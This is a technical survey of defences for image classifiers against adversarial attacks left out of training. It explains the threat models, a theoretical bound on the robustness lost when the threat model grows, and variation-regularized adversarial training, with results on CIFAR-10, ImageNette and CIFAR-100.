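# Regularization and continual adaptation for robustness to unforeseen attacks

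## Why adversarial training fails against attacks it did not include

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a machine-learning model gives the wrong answer. Researchers have studied the problem mostly in image classifiers. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, trained a small network that correctly read 99.2% of the handwritten digits in its test set. When they shifted every pixel once in the direction that raised the network's error, its accuracy fell to 6.4%.

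The standard defence, adversarial training, finds alterations that fool the model and trains the model on them. This gives useful protection against the kind of alteration used in training, but often almost none against other kinds. That is a serious gap because attackers can choose their methods after the defender has released the model. Two lines of research try to narrow it. One adds a penalty, or regularizer, to training so that the model loses less robustness when the attack changes. The other quickly updates a released model whenever a new attack appears, while trying to preserve the model's existing robustness.

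### Threat models

A classifier with K classes turns an input into K scores, called logits, and picks the class with the highest score. Exponentiating the logits and dividing each result by the sum of the results gives probabilities. The usual training loss, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the correct class's probability. An attacker tries to alter the input so that an incorrect class has the highest logit.

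The threat model limits the attacker by specifying which altered inputs are allowed for each original input. Without a limit, the attacker could replace a photograph of a cat with one of a lorry. Most work uses an ℓp ball, which contains all inputs within a fixed radius ε of the original. The ℓ∞ distance is the largest change to any single number in the image, the ℓ2 distance is the straight-line distance (the square root of the sum of the squared changes), and the ℓ1 distance is the sum of the absolute changes.

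The main test bed is CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Each image is 32 by 32 pixels in three colours, which makes 3,072 numbers, scaled to run from 0 to 1. Two common limits on an attacker's changes are an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 and an ℓ2 radius of 0.5. The ℓ∞ limit lets the attacker move every number by about 3% of its range, and a change that does this in full has an ℓ2 length of about 1.74, well outside the ℓ2 ball. The ℓ2 limit lets the attacker change a single number by half its range, which is well outside the ℓ∞ ball. Neither ball contains the other, so a model that resists attacks within one may fail against attacks within the other.

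These distances are also a poor guide to what people notice. Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples*, gave the example of an image shifted by one pixel, which looks the same as before and yet lies at a large ℓ2 distance from the original. If neighbouring values in a CIFAR-10 image typically differ by 0.05, the shift has an ℓ2 length of about 2.8, more than five times the common radius. Several attacks therefore use other threat models:

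- StAdv, from the same paper, moves pixels along a smooth field of small displacements and so warps the picture.
- Recolor, from *Functional Adversarial Attacks* (2019), applies one colour-mapping function to the whole image, with a cap on how far a colour may move in each dimension of the colour space.
- The JPEG attack alters the coefficients that JPEG compression uses to encode the image.
- The snow attack overlays flakes and tunes them to cause an error.
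- The Gabor attack adds a tuned noise of fine stripes.
- The elastic attack stretches and squeezes small regions of the image.

The last four attacks come from a test suite in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019), which introduced the term "unforeseen attack". The paper tested the defences of the time against the suite and found little robustness to attacks missing from training.

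### Training on the worst case

Mądry and colleagues wrote adversarial training as one optimization problem nested inside another:

min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ denotes the model's parameters, x an image, y its correct label, L the loss and S the set of permitted alterations. The inner maximization searches for the alteration δ in S that maximizes the loss, as an attacker would. The outer minimization adjusts the parameters to reduce this worst-case loss, averaged over the data.

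Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so they approximated it with projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts from a random point in the ball around x and repeats one update:

x ← Π( x + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y)) )

The gradient ∇ₓL gives the direction in which changing the image raises the loss fastest. PGD takes a step of size α along the gradient's sign, and if the step leaves the ball, the projection Π moves the image back to the nearest point inside. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), an older attack used for the 6.4% result above, takes a single full-sized step without the random start. After PGD, training proceeds as usual on the altered images.

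For CIFAR-10, adversarial training used seven attack steps of size 2 within an ℓ∞ radius of 8, on a pixel scale of 0 to 255. The network classified 87.3% of unaltered images correctly and 45.8% of images altered by a 20-step PGD attack. The same architecture reached 95.2% on unaltered images with ordinary training, so adversarial training lowered that accuracy by about eight points.

A low value of the nested problem guarantees that no alteration in S does much damage. The guarantee does not extend beyond S, because the training objective has no term for alterations outside it. Mądry and colleagues acknowledged this limit when they left richer notions of visual similarity to future work, and in their tests the accuracy of the digit network fell sharply soon after the attack's radius passed the one used in training. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026)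 reports that robustness learned at one radius still generalizes poorly to others, and that training at a larger radius reduces both clean accuracy and robustness to small alterations. Training a separate model for each radius avoids the trade-off, but the resources required grow in proportion to the number of radii.

### A better search is not a new threat model

Robust accuracy is the share of test examples that a model still classifies correctly under a given attack. It depends on both the attack space, or threat model, and the procedure that searches it. *Position* (Dai, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) separates these two, which people often conflate when they speak of a "new attack". Many procedures can search the same threat model, and none is sure to find the worst point. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper limit on the true value, and a better search can only lower the measurement.

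Accuracy can fall sharply when an attack of the same kind searches for more steps. In *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* (Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2022), a network trained on Recolor examples kept 86.62% accuracy against the ten-step search used in training. Because the network had fitted to that short search, it kept only 39.11% against a 100-step search of the same kind.

To make such errors rarer, *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks for perturbations bounded in an ℓp norm. Two are versions of PGD that set their own step sizes. FAB searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the model's decision. Square Attack uses random search and needs only the model's scores. AutoAttack counts the model as failing on an image if any of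 the four attacks succeeds.

The variety of attacks matters because a single attack can fail and make a weak model look robust. When a model assigns its answer a probability very close to 1, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss rounds to zero and ordinary PGD has no direction to follow. Croce and Hein therefore gave one of their two PGD versions a loss built from ratios of differences between logits, which stays the same when all the logits are multiplied by a constant. On one defence, the cross-entropy version alone left an accuracy of 79.67%, while the full set of attacks, AutoAttack, left 40.22%. Across 49 models without random components, AutoAttack found lower robust accuracy than the original papers had published for all but one, and the difference exceeded ten percentage points for 13. The CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues fell only from 47.04% to 44.04%, while another defence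 fell from 31.4% to zero. AutoAttack has since become the common test of robustness. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) reports that RobustBench, a public leaderboard, uses it to rank more than 120 defence models.

When a better search breaks a model, the defender had the right set of alterations but searched it badly. Mądry and colleagues found, for example, that networks trained on FGSM examples at large radii had no robustness to PGD within the same ball. The natural repair is a stronger search during training, but this does not always work. *Deepfake detectors are DUMB* (2026) reports results for five detectors of faked faces. After adversarial training on PGD examples, PGD succeeded at most 0.3% of the time, but FGSM, usually the weaker search, succeeded between 7% and 43% of the time. Detectors that withstood the worst points in the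 ball would have withstood both attacks, so these had apparently learned to recognize the traces that PGD leaves.

A new threat model is a harder problem, because even solving the training problem perfectly would give no assurance against it. The term "unforeseen attack" best fits this case, where the attack comes from a threat model that the defender did not use in training. The threat model used in training is called the source, and the one the attacker uses after deployment is called the target.

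### What one omitted threat model costs

Dai and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer image network, on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs (passes through the data) with ten-step PGD, once within an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 and once within an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. They then tested each model against both its source threat model, the one used in training, and another one. They measured union accuracy, the share of test images that the model classifies correctly under every attack in a stated list. Union accuracy can never exceed the accuracy under the most damaging attack on the list, and it is usually lower because different attacks fool the model on different images.

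| What the attacker may use | Trained on ℓ2, radius 0.5 | Trained on ℓ∞, radius 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (clean images) | 88.49% | 82.83% |
| Source threat model | 66.65% | 47.47% |
| Source and ℓ2, radius 1 | 34.72% | 24.94% |
| Source and ℓ∞, radius 12/255 | 6.44% | 28.09% |
| Source and Recolor | 66.52% | 47.47% |
| Source and StAdv | 0.76% | 4.38% |
| All of these together | 0.33% | 2.48% |

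The network trained on ℓ2 examples withstands ℓ2 attacks on two images in three. When the attacker can also warp the image with StAdv, the network withstands both attacks on fewer than one image in a hundred. Repeating the training from three random starting points gave an average of 1.21%, with a standard deviation of 0.46, so a single unlucky run does not explain the result. Other attacks also reduce robustness, but by less. The same network withstood both the ℓ2 attack and the elastic attack on 13.49% of images. When one version of the JPEG attack replaced the elastic attack, the figure was 6.42%. With another version, which limits the largest change to any coefficient, it was 48.73%.

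Adversarial training fails against these attacks partly because they can move an image much farther than the training attacks did. An ℓ∞ alteration of 12/255 can have an ℓ2 length of 2.6 on a CIFAR-10 image, five times the training radius. On ImageNette, a ten-class collection of larger photographs resized to 224 by 224 pixels, the same alteration can reach an ℓ2 length of 18, and the accuracy of a network trained there within an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 fell from 84.99% to zero. Warping an image also easily moves it far beyond the training radius.

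Some networks, however, can keep much of their robustness against an attack left out of training. The robust accuracy of an ImageNette network trained on ℓ∞ examples fell from 49.63% to 34.27% when the attacker added StAdv. How much robustness carries over depends on the data and on the pairing of training attack and new attack, so a defender who does not know the new attack cannot predict the loss in advance.

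The table's Recolor figure, which suggests that the attack does little harm, is less trustworthy than the others. When Dai and colleagues trained the same ℓ2 network with one or three PGD steps instead of ten, source accuracy barely changed, but accuracy with Recolor was 33.43% with one step and 36.41% with three. Another of their networks scores 67.30% against Recolor and the source together and 60.07% against Recolor alone. Adding attacks cannot raise accuracy, so the two tests probably used Recolor searches of different strength. Some of the apparent transfer may therefore be due to a weak search.

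The failure apparently isn't due to the network being too small to resist so many kinds of alteration. When Dai and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 directly on all four targets (the two larger balls, StAdv and Recolor), it kept 38.90% accuracy against StAdv and 27.23% against the four together, with clean accuracy down to 77.81%. A much wider network trained the same way managed only 4.98% on the four together, which they thought might be due to too short a training run. Including the right threat models therefore helps a good deal, but the defender must know them beforehand.

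### Where a defender can act

Most research has treated defence as a one-round game. The defender trains and releases a model, the attacker attacks it, and if the attack succeeds, the defender starts over from scratch. Dai and colleagues object in a 2024 position paper that real defenders keep learning about attacks after release and should use what they learn.

Before release, the defender can train on several known threat models, or add a penalty such as variation regularization, which discourages large changes in the model's internal features within the source threat model. Either may give some robustness to attacks nobody has thought of yet, but it would be unwise to rely on that alone. When researchers tested such defences on a broad range of attacks, the best one had 3.3% accuracy against the attack it handled worst. Dai and colleagues take this result as a reason to plan beyond the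 first release.

When someone discovers a new attack, the defender can add it to training and replace the model. Speed matters most because the released model stays vulnerable until the replacement is ready, but retraining from scratch on a growing list of attacks is slow.

The replacement model must also stay robust to the attacks the old model could resist, because attackers can still use them. Training on a new attack can lower this robustness, an effect known as forgetting.

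## A bound on the robustness lost when the threat model grows

A defender can measure a model's loss under the attacks used in training, but not under an attack that nobody has described yet. In *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, Dai and colleagues proved an upper bound on the difference between the two losses. The bound depends on how far an attacker can move the model's internal features, and the defender can partly control that distance during training.

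### Splitting the gap in two

Write S(x) for the set of altered inputs that the source threat model allows for an input x, and T(x) for the set that the target allows. Both sets include x itself. The expected loss of a model f under a threat model N is

L(f, N) = E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over x′ in N(x) of loss(f(x′), y) ]

If T(x) lies inside S(x), the defender loses no robustness, because the worst input in T(x) can be no worse than the worst input in S(x). Dai and colleagues study the opposite case, where S(x) lies strictly inside T(x), so the attacker can choose any input the defender trained against, as well as others.

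Letting T be the union of the source and the new threat model satisfies this assumption even when neither contains the other, as with the usual ℓ2 and ℓ∞ balls. This is why the earlier table of losses paired each new attack with the source. An upper bound on the loss under the union also holds for the new threat model alone. In *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025) later proved a related bound that does not need the assumption.

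The defender does not know L(f, S) exactly either, only its average over the training examples, L̂(f, S). The total gap therefore has two parts:

L(f, T) − L̂(f, S) = [ L(f, T) − L(f, S) ] + [ L(f, S) − L̂(f, S) ]

The last bracket is the sample generalization gap, which arises because the model is applied to new images under the same threat model. Earlier work had bounded this gap. The other bracket is the threat-model generalization gap, which would remain even with unlimited data. Dai and colleagues knew of no earlier bound on it.

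### Variation and the proof

The bound applies to a model split into two functions. A feature extractor h turns the input into a list of numbers, and a top classifier g turns those numbers into logits. The split can come at any layer. Dai and colleagues assigned every layer to h in most of their experiments, so the features are the logits and g leaves them unchanged.

The variation of h across a threat model N is

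V(h, N) = E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over x₁, x₂ in N(x) of ‖h(x₁) − h(x₂)‖₂ ]

It is computed without labels, by finding the two permitted alterations of each image whose features are farthest apart and averaging that distance over the data.

The proof also needs the loss and the top classifier to be Lipschitz, which means that their outputs change by at most a constant times the distance their inputs move. Call the constants ρ for the loss and σ for g. Cross-entropy satisfies this with ρ = √2, because its gradient with respect to the logits never has a length above √2. The argument then runs as follows:

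1. For one image, let x₁ be the worst input in T(x) and x₂ the worst input in S(x). The image contributes loss(f(x₁), y) − loss(f(x₂), y) to the gap.
2. Because the loss is ρ-Lipschitz, this difference is at most ρ‖f(x₁) − f(x₂)‖₂.
3. Because g is σ-Lipschitz, that is at most ρσ‖h(x₁) − h(x₂)‖₂.
4. S(x) lies inside T(x), so x₂ belongs to T(x) as well. The distance between the two sets of features cannot exceed the largest such distance within T(x).
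5. Averaging over the data gives L(f, T) − L(f, S) ≤ ρσ · V(h, T).

This is the core of the paper's Theorem 4.2. It holds for any data distribution and any training method, but it does not limit the source loss L(f, S). A small gap is useful only if the source loss is also low. For example, an extractor that ignores its input has zero variation and therefore no gap, but the resulting classifier is useless.

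### From target variation to source variation

The defender still cannot compute V(h, T), because T is unknown. To replace it with V(h, S), Dai and colleagues borrowed expansion functions from research on changes in the data. In *Towards a Theoretical Framework of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Ye, Xie and colleagues (2021) studied classifiers trained in some environments and used in others. Their version of variation measures how much a feature's distribution differs between environments, and they introduced expansion functions to bound how much that variation can grow when new environments arrive.

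Carried over to threat models, an expansion function s from S to T must have three properties:

- It never decreases, and s(v) is at least v.
- s(0) = 0, and s(v) approaches 0 as v does.
- V(h, T) ≤ s(V(h, S)) for every extractor h that the chosen class of models can express.

When such a function exists, the theorem gives Corollary 4.4 of the paper:

L(f, T) − L(f, S) ≤ ρσ · s(V(h, S))

The defender can use this bound without knowing s. Since s never decreases, lowering the source variation never raises the bound for any target that has an expansion function. Since s(v) approaches 0 as v does, driving the source variation towards zero also drives the bound to zero. These properties motivate adding a penalty on source variation to adversarial training.

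For some pairs of threat models, no expansion function exists. Suppose the defender trains only on clean images, so that S(x) contains only x. Then V(h, S) is zero for every extractor h, because x can only be compared with itself. An expansion function would have to return 0 here and also be at least V(h, T), which is positive for any extractor that responds to the attack. The argument therefore does not apply to ordinary training unless the class of models is restricted, for example to extractors with constant output.

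Ye and colleagues give a similar example. In every training environment, images in one class have a red background and those in the other have a blue one, but the colours are swapped in the new environments. Background colour is perfectly stable in training and predicts the class perfectly, so nothing in the training data indicates that the swap will happen.

They also required the inequality to hold only for informative features, those that help tell the classes apart, because a feature that captures noise may be stable in training but vary widely elsewhere. Dai and colleagues dropped this condition, so their inequality must hold for every extractor in the class, including uninformative ones, which makes an expansion function harder to find.

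### A worked case with linear features

For linear extractors a short scaling argument gives an expansion function. Let h(x) = Wx + b, so that moving the input by δ moves the features by Wδ. Suppose that T fits inside S enlarged k times about x, so that whenever x + δ is in T(x), x + δ/k is in S(x). For any two inputs x + δ₁ and x + δ₂ in T(x),

‖W(δ₁ − δ₂)‖₂ = k · ‖W(δ₁/k − δ₂/k)‖₂

The right-hand side is k times the distance between the features of two inputs in S(x). Taking the maximum and averaging over the data gives V(h, T) ≤ k · V(h, S), so s(v) = kv is an expansion function. The argument still holds when pixel values must stay between 0 and 1, because every image on the straight line between the original and a valid altered image is also valid.

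On CIFAR-10, if the source threat model is the usual ℓ2 ball of radius 0.5 and the usual ℓ∞ ball of radius 8/255 is added, k is about 3.5, because perturbations in the ℓ∞ ball reach an ℓ2 length of about 1.74. In the other direction, an ℓ2 perturbation can change a single input value by 0.5, which is about 15.9 times the ℓ∞ limit.

These are worst cases over all linear extractors. A feature that depends on a single input number reaches the factor of 15.9. But for a feature that adds up all 3,072 numbers, the ℓ∞ ball causes 3.5 times as much movement as the ℓ2 ball, so adding the ℓ2 ball to an ℓ∞ source does not increase the maximum movement.

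Dai and colleagues' theorem for this setting also yields a linear expansion function, but it makes the extra assumption that the condition number of W, the ratio of its largest singular value to its smallest, is at most B. Singular values measure how strongly a matrix stretches different directions. They need this assumption because they bound the target variation from above with the largest singular value and the source variation from below with the smallest.

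The scaling argument compares the same matrix with itself, so it needs no assumption about singular values. That assumption is also restrictive. If the smallest singular value means the least that W stretches any direction, as it does in their proof, it is zero whenever there are fewer features than input numbers, as with ten logits and 3,072 inputs. Their formula also gives much larger slopes. When the ℓ∞ radius doubles on CIFAR-10, it gives a slope of at least 111, while scaling gives 2.

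The paper's experiment with random linear extractors agrees with the smaller values. With an ℓ2 source of radius 0.01 and an ℓ∞ target of radius 0.05, the largest ratio of target to source variation among 100 extractors was about 21 for inputs of 25 numbers and 39.09 for inputs of 100. The scaling argument gives upper limits of 25 and 50, respectively.

The argument requires a finite k, so the source must allow some movement in every direction the target uses. If the source allows changes only to the top half of an image and the target also allows changes to the bottom half, a feature that depends only on the bottom half has zero source variation and positive target variation, so even linear extractors have no expansion function.

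### Measurements on deep networks

Dai and colleagues acknowledge that they have no proof for deep networks, which are not linear, so they examined trained networks instead. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 from each source, with and without a penalty on variation. They saved each network every ten epochs and at its best epoch, which gave 315 saved networks per source. To estimate the variation of each, they started from two random points in the ball and moved both by gradient steps that pushed their logits apart.

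For the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ sources, target variation grew less than proportionally with source variation, and a straight line through the origin lay above all the points. Such lines were also found for StAdv targets. A suggested explanation is that neural networks are piecewise linear.

The existence of a line is weak evidence by itself, because some line through the origin lies above any finite set of points as long as no network has zero source variation. The 315 networks are also repeated snapshots of far fewer training runs. The slope is informative, but it depends on the networks as well as on the threat models. For ℓ∞ targets, 300 randomly initialized networks gave smaller slopes than the trained ones.

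With StAdv as the source attack, the relation across 60 networks trained on small warps was steep near zero and flatter further out, so a single line fitted it badly. The scaling argument would not apply here even to linear features, because no enlargement of the set of warps contains an ℓ2 or ℓ∞ ball. A warp has two displacements for each of 1,024 pixels, or 2,048 numbers, too few to reach every direction in a 3,072-dimensional space.

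Dai and colleagues then used the slopes to predict the cross-entropy loss under each target and compared the predictions with the losses that attacks produced. In the table, each target includes the source.

| Source | Target | Predicted, no penalty | Measured, no penalty | Predicted, with penalty | Measured, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | ℓ∞, 16/255 | 12.85 | 2.44 | 3.64 | 1.76 |
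| ℓ∞, 8/255 | ℓ2, 0.5 | 7.86 | 0.93 | 2.64 | 1.27 |
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | StAdv | 9.87 | 5.13 | 3.05 | 2.11 |
| ℓ2, 0.5 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 18.52 | 2.65 | 5.38 | 1.77 |
| ℓ2, 0.5 | ℓ2, 1 | 1.91 | 1.93 | 1.16 | 1.51 |
| ℓ2, 0.5 | StAdv | 16.51 | 12.26 | 4.88 | 2.10 |

In both results for the larger ℓ2 ball, the measured loss is above what should be an upper limit. The theorem rules this out, so one of the measurements must be inaccurate. The network with the penalty had a source loss of 0.85 and a source variation of 0.20. For its loss to reach 1.51, its target variation must be at least (1.51 − 0.85)/√2, or 0.47, which is more than twice the source variation. Under the fitted line, the target variation could be only about 1.1 times the source variation.

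The most likely explanation is that the search failed to find the two most distant points, since any such search can only underestimate variation. This would also explain why the slope from the ℓ2 source to the ℓ∞ target, calculated back from the predictions with ρ = √2, is about 16, although the slope for a linear extractor cannot exceed 3.5. If the search found too little variation in the ℓ2 ball, the ratio would be too high. The measured slopes are therefore rough estimates, and those for the ℓ2 source are unreliable.

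### How much the bound guarantees

Dai and colleagues call their bounds "quite loose", and most of the table supports that description. The looseness matters because a defender cares about accuracy, and the theorem does not apply to accuracy directly. The error on an example jumps from 0 to 1 at the decision boundary, so it is not Lipschitz. A limit on cross-entropy can still imply a limit on errors. When the model answers wrongly, it gives the correct class a probability of at most one half, so the loss is at least ln 2, or about 0.69. An average loss below 0.69 therefore guarantees that some answers are right. Every prediction in the table is above that value, so none guarantees any robust accuracy.

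The bound is loose partly because the fourth step of the proof replaces the distance between the two worst inputs with the largest distance between any two inputs in T(x). For the network trained on ℓ∞ examples, adding the ℓ2 ball to the threat model raises neither the measured variation nor the loss. The bound still adds √2 · 4.90, or 6.93, to the loss because it counts all the variation already present in the source threat model.

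Dai and colleagues prove a tighter bound that avoids this. It uses the largest distance in feature space from any altered input in T(x) to the nearest input in S(x). This distance is zero when the two threat models coincide. For linear features and a ball whose radius doubles, it is a quarter of the value from the original bound. Evaluating the tighter bound requires knowing the target, so it is more useful for judging which targets are hard to reach from a given source than for training.

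The lack of a proof for deep networks is a more serious weakness, and no proof can cover networks of unlimited size. Suppose a feature equals zero at every image within an ℓ∞ distance of 8/255 of some dataset image, and beyond that grows with the ℓ∞ distance to the nearest dataset image. Its variation is zero under the ℓ∞ source but positive under any target that reaches farther from the data, so no expansion function exists. The feature is piecewise linear, so a large enough standard network can represent it. A penalty on source variation could in principle push a network towards such a solution, which is flat within the source threat model and steep just outside it. The measurements suggest that training does not usually produce such a solution, but they cover only one architecture on one dataset.

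### Learners that can query the attacker

All of this assumes that the learner never sees the target. *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2021) instead assumes nothing about how the unknown threat model relates to a known one, but gives the learner a perfect attack oracle. The learner submits a classifier and a labelled example, and the oracle either certifies that no permitted alteration causes an error or returns one that does.

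Their simplest algorithm queries the oracle about each training example in turn. Whenever the oracle returns a successful attack, the algorithm uses it to correct the classifier, and it stops after a full pass without failures. If some classifier in the class is perfectly robust, the number of corrections cannot exceed the Littlestone dimension of the class, which is the number of mistakes the best possible learner may have to make when examples arrive one at a time. The number of training examples the algorithm needs grows in proportion to this dimension.

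This guarantee has no counterpart to the expansion function and no slack from Lipschitz constants. But it requires an oracle that can carry out the attack perfectly, which Montasser and colleagues note is generally intractable even for simple threat models. The Littlestone dimension is also infinite for many ordinary classes, including linear classifiers on real-valued inputs, and they prove that no learner in their setting can succeed on such a class against every threat model.

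Partial knowledge of the threat model removes some of this difficulty. Lechner, Pathak and Urner assume in *Adversarially Robust Learning with Uncertain Perturbation Sets* that the true threat model belongs to a known family. In the easiest case, the family consists of balls under one distance, and the learner doesn't know the radius. If some classifier in the class is perfectly robust at the true radius, the learner needs no oracle, because it can look for the largest radius at which some classifier still makes no errors on the training data. This works for every class of finite VC dimension, a much broader group that includes linear classifiers with a fixed number of inputs.

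When no perfectly robust classifier exists, training data alone are not enough even for this simple family, but access to the oracle makes learning possible again. Lechner and colleagues also point out that when two possible threat models require different classifiers, no learner can satisfy both from training data alone. Dai and colleagues' bound is compatible with this because it limits the gap only where an expansion function exists and does not guarantee that the source loss can be low.

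Montasser and colleagues also consider an imperfect attacker whom the defender encounters only after releasing the classifier. The attacker knows the current classifier and tries to fool it on a stream of new examples. After each successful attack, the learner sees the altered input with its correct label and updates the classifier. If the class contains a perfectly robust classifier, the number of successful attacks against a suitable learner is at most the class's Littlestone dimension, whatever the threat model.

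## Training with a penalty on variation

Dai and colleagues turned their bound into a training method called adversarial training with variation regularization (AT-VR). The method adds source variation to the training loss:

min over f of (1/n) Σᵢ [ max over x′ in S(xᵢ) of loss(f(x′), yᵢ) + λ · max over x₁, x₂ in S(xᵢ) of ‖h(x₁) − h(x₂)‖₂ ]

The weight λ controls the strength of the variation penalty, and λ = 0 gives ordinary adversarial training. The loss term depends only on the worst altered version of each image, while the variation penalty grows with any movement of the features under alterations the source threat model allows, even when the answer stays correct.

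### One training step

For a source threat model that is an ℓp ball, training on one image works as follows:

1. Ten steps of PGD search the ball for an altered image x′ with a high loss.
2. A separate search starts from two random points x₁ and x₂ in the ball. At each of ten steps, it computes the distance between their features, moves both points in the directions that increase the distance fastest, and projects them back into the ball.
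3. The final distance, multiplied by λ, is added to the loss at x′, and the optimizer adjusts the network's parameters to reduce the sum.

The two starting points must differ, because the distance between identical points is zero and gives the search no direction to follow.

Other threat models need a different search. With StAdv as the source, the search looks for two warps of the image whose features are far apart and subtracts a penalty for warps that are not smooth.

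The features are usually the logits, but Dai and colleagues also tried the layer that feeds the final fully connected part of the network. Penalizing that layer is weaker in theory, because the network could lower the penalty by shrinking its features and enlarging the last layer's weights, without making the logits steadier. In practice the results were similar. For a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 trained on ℓ2 examples, the best union accuracy was 10.83% with the penalty on that layer and 11.77% with it on the logits.

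The search for two points makes training take up to three times as much computation. Ordinary adversarial training passes each image through the network about 11 times per update, ten times for PGD and once to adjust the parameters. The variation search adds 20 passes, and the final update needs two more, for a total of 33.

A shorter search can recover most of the benefit. Dai and colleagues trained the ℓ2 network with a single step for both the attack and the variation search, which takes about six passes by the same count. Its union accuracy was 10.09%, compared with 0.33% for ten-step training without the penalty. Using a single step did not work for ℓ∞ sources, where single-step adversarial training already performs poorly.

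### Results across datasets and networks

The main experiments used CIFAR-10, ImageNette and CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes and the same image size as CIFAR-10. Besides ResNet-18, Dai and colleagues trained two networks on CIFAR-10, WRN-28-10, a much wider residual network with 28 layers, and VGG-16, an older 16-layer design. They trained each network with one source, either the usual ℓ2 ball or the usual ℓ∞ ball.

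Each cell below gives percent accuracy without the penalty, then with it. In the columns for new attacks, an image counts as correct only if the network also withstands the source attack on it. The last column also includes Recolor.

| Data and network | Source | λ | Clean | Source | ℓ∞, 12/255 | ℓ2, 1 | StAdv | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | ℓ2 | 1 | 88.49 → 85.21 | 66.65 → 67.38 | 6.44 → 13.43 | 34.72 → 40.74 | 0.76 → 34.40 | 0.33 → 11.77 |
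| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | ℓ∞ | 0.5 | 82.83 → 72.91 | 47.47 → 48.84 | 28.09 → 33.69 | 24.94 → 24.38 | 4.38 → 18.62 | 2.48 → 12.59 |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-28-10 | ℓ∞ | 0.7 | 85.93 → 72.73 | 49.86 → 49.94 | 28.73 → 35.11 | 20.89 → 22.30 | 2.28 → 25.33 | 1.10 → 14.72 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | ℓ∞ | 0.1 | 79.67 → 77.80 | 44.36 → 45.42 | 26.14 → 28.41 | 30.82 → 32.08 | 7.31 → 10.57 | 4.35 → 6.83 |
| ImageNette, ResNet-18 | ℓ2 | 1 | 88.94 → 85.22 | 84.99 → 83.08 | 0.00 → 9.53 | 79.08 → 80.43 | 1.27 → 18.04 | 0.00 → 6.80 |
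| ImageNette, ResNet-18 | ℓ∞ | 0.1 | 80.56 → 78.01 | 49.63 → 50.80 | 32.38 → 35.57 | 49.63 → 50.80 | 34.27 → 42.37 | 25.68 → 31.82 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | ℓ2 | 0.75 | 60.92 → 51.53 | 36.01 → 38.26 | 3.98 → 11.47 | 16.90 → 25.65 | 1.80 → 5.12 | 0.40 → 3.11 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | ℓ∞ | 0.2 | 54.94 → 48.97 | 22.74 → 25.04 | 12.61 → 16.48 | 14.40 → 15.82 | 3.99 → 4.96 | 2.42 → 3.48 |

The penalty raised union accuracy in all eight cases and changed source accuracy by less than 2.5 points. It also lowered clean accuracy every time, by 1.9 to 13.2 points. Dai and colleagues suggest that the penalty smooths the decision boundary, which may prevent the network from fitting some images well.

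The gains on CIFAR-10 are too large to be chance variation between runs. Over three runs of the ℓ2 network, average union accuracy rose from 0.52% to 11.58%, with standard deviations below 0.4. The StAdv figure varied more, averaging 33.70% with a standard deviation of 5.27. The other datasets and networks had only one run each. For every network, Dai and colleagues reported results from the epoch with the highest robust accuracy on the test images, so all the figures in the table are slightly optimistic.

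The ℓ2 network also became more robust to attacks outside the table. When the attacker could use the elastic attack as well as the source attack, accuracy rose from 13.49% to 25.67%. It rose from 6.42% to 21.75% for one version of the JPEG attack, and from 31.75% to 47.58% for a Wasserstein attack, which limits how much pixel intensity moves and how far.

Even with the penalty, the CIFAR-10 networks fail on at least 85% of images when the attacker can choose among all the listed attacks. On the four targets alone, the best penalized ResNet-18 had 11.27% union accuracy, compared with 27.23% from training directly on those targets. The difference was smaller on ImageNette, where the penalized ℓ∞ network reached 31.03% and direct training reached 37.25%. The penalized network also had higher clean accuracy, at 78.01% compared with 69.32%.

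### Choosing the strength of the penalty

A stronger penalty usually raises union accuracy and lowers clean accuracy, but as λ grows, each point of union accuracy gained comes with a larger loss of clean accuracy. For the ℓ2 ResNet-18, averaged over three runs, λ = 0.25 raised union accuracy from 0.52% to 5.93% and lowered clean accuracy by 0.9 points. Raising λ to 1 added another 5.7 points of union accuracy and lowered clean accuracy by another 2.7 points.

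The change is sharper for WRN-28-10. When λ increased from 0.5 to 0.7, its clean accuracy fell from 80.43% to 72.73%, while its union accuracy rose only from 12.06% to 14.72%. This last increase in λ accounts for more than half of the 13-point loss in clean accuracy shown in the table.

On CIFAR-100, a stronger penalty eventually stopped helping. With the ℓ∞ source, union accuracy peaked at 3.48% when λ was 0.2 and fell to 3.07% when λ was 0.3.

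In six of the eight cases in the table, the λ shown gave the highest union accuracy of all values tested. A real defender could not choose λ this way, because measuring union accuracy requires attacks that the defender does not yet know. The defender could instead decide how much clean accuracy to give up and use the largest λ that stays within that limit, or tune λ on a few known attacks held out of training.

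### Larger radii and smaller gains

Dai and colleagues also measured how the loss grows when the attacker uses a larger radius. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with different values of λ and attacked them within ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 balls of increasing size. The gap between source loss and target loss shrank as λ increased, for all three kinds of ball and both sources. For example, when the ℓ∞ radius increased from 8/255 to 16/255, the loss rose by 1.51 for the unpenalized network and by 0.50 for the penalized one.

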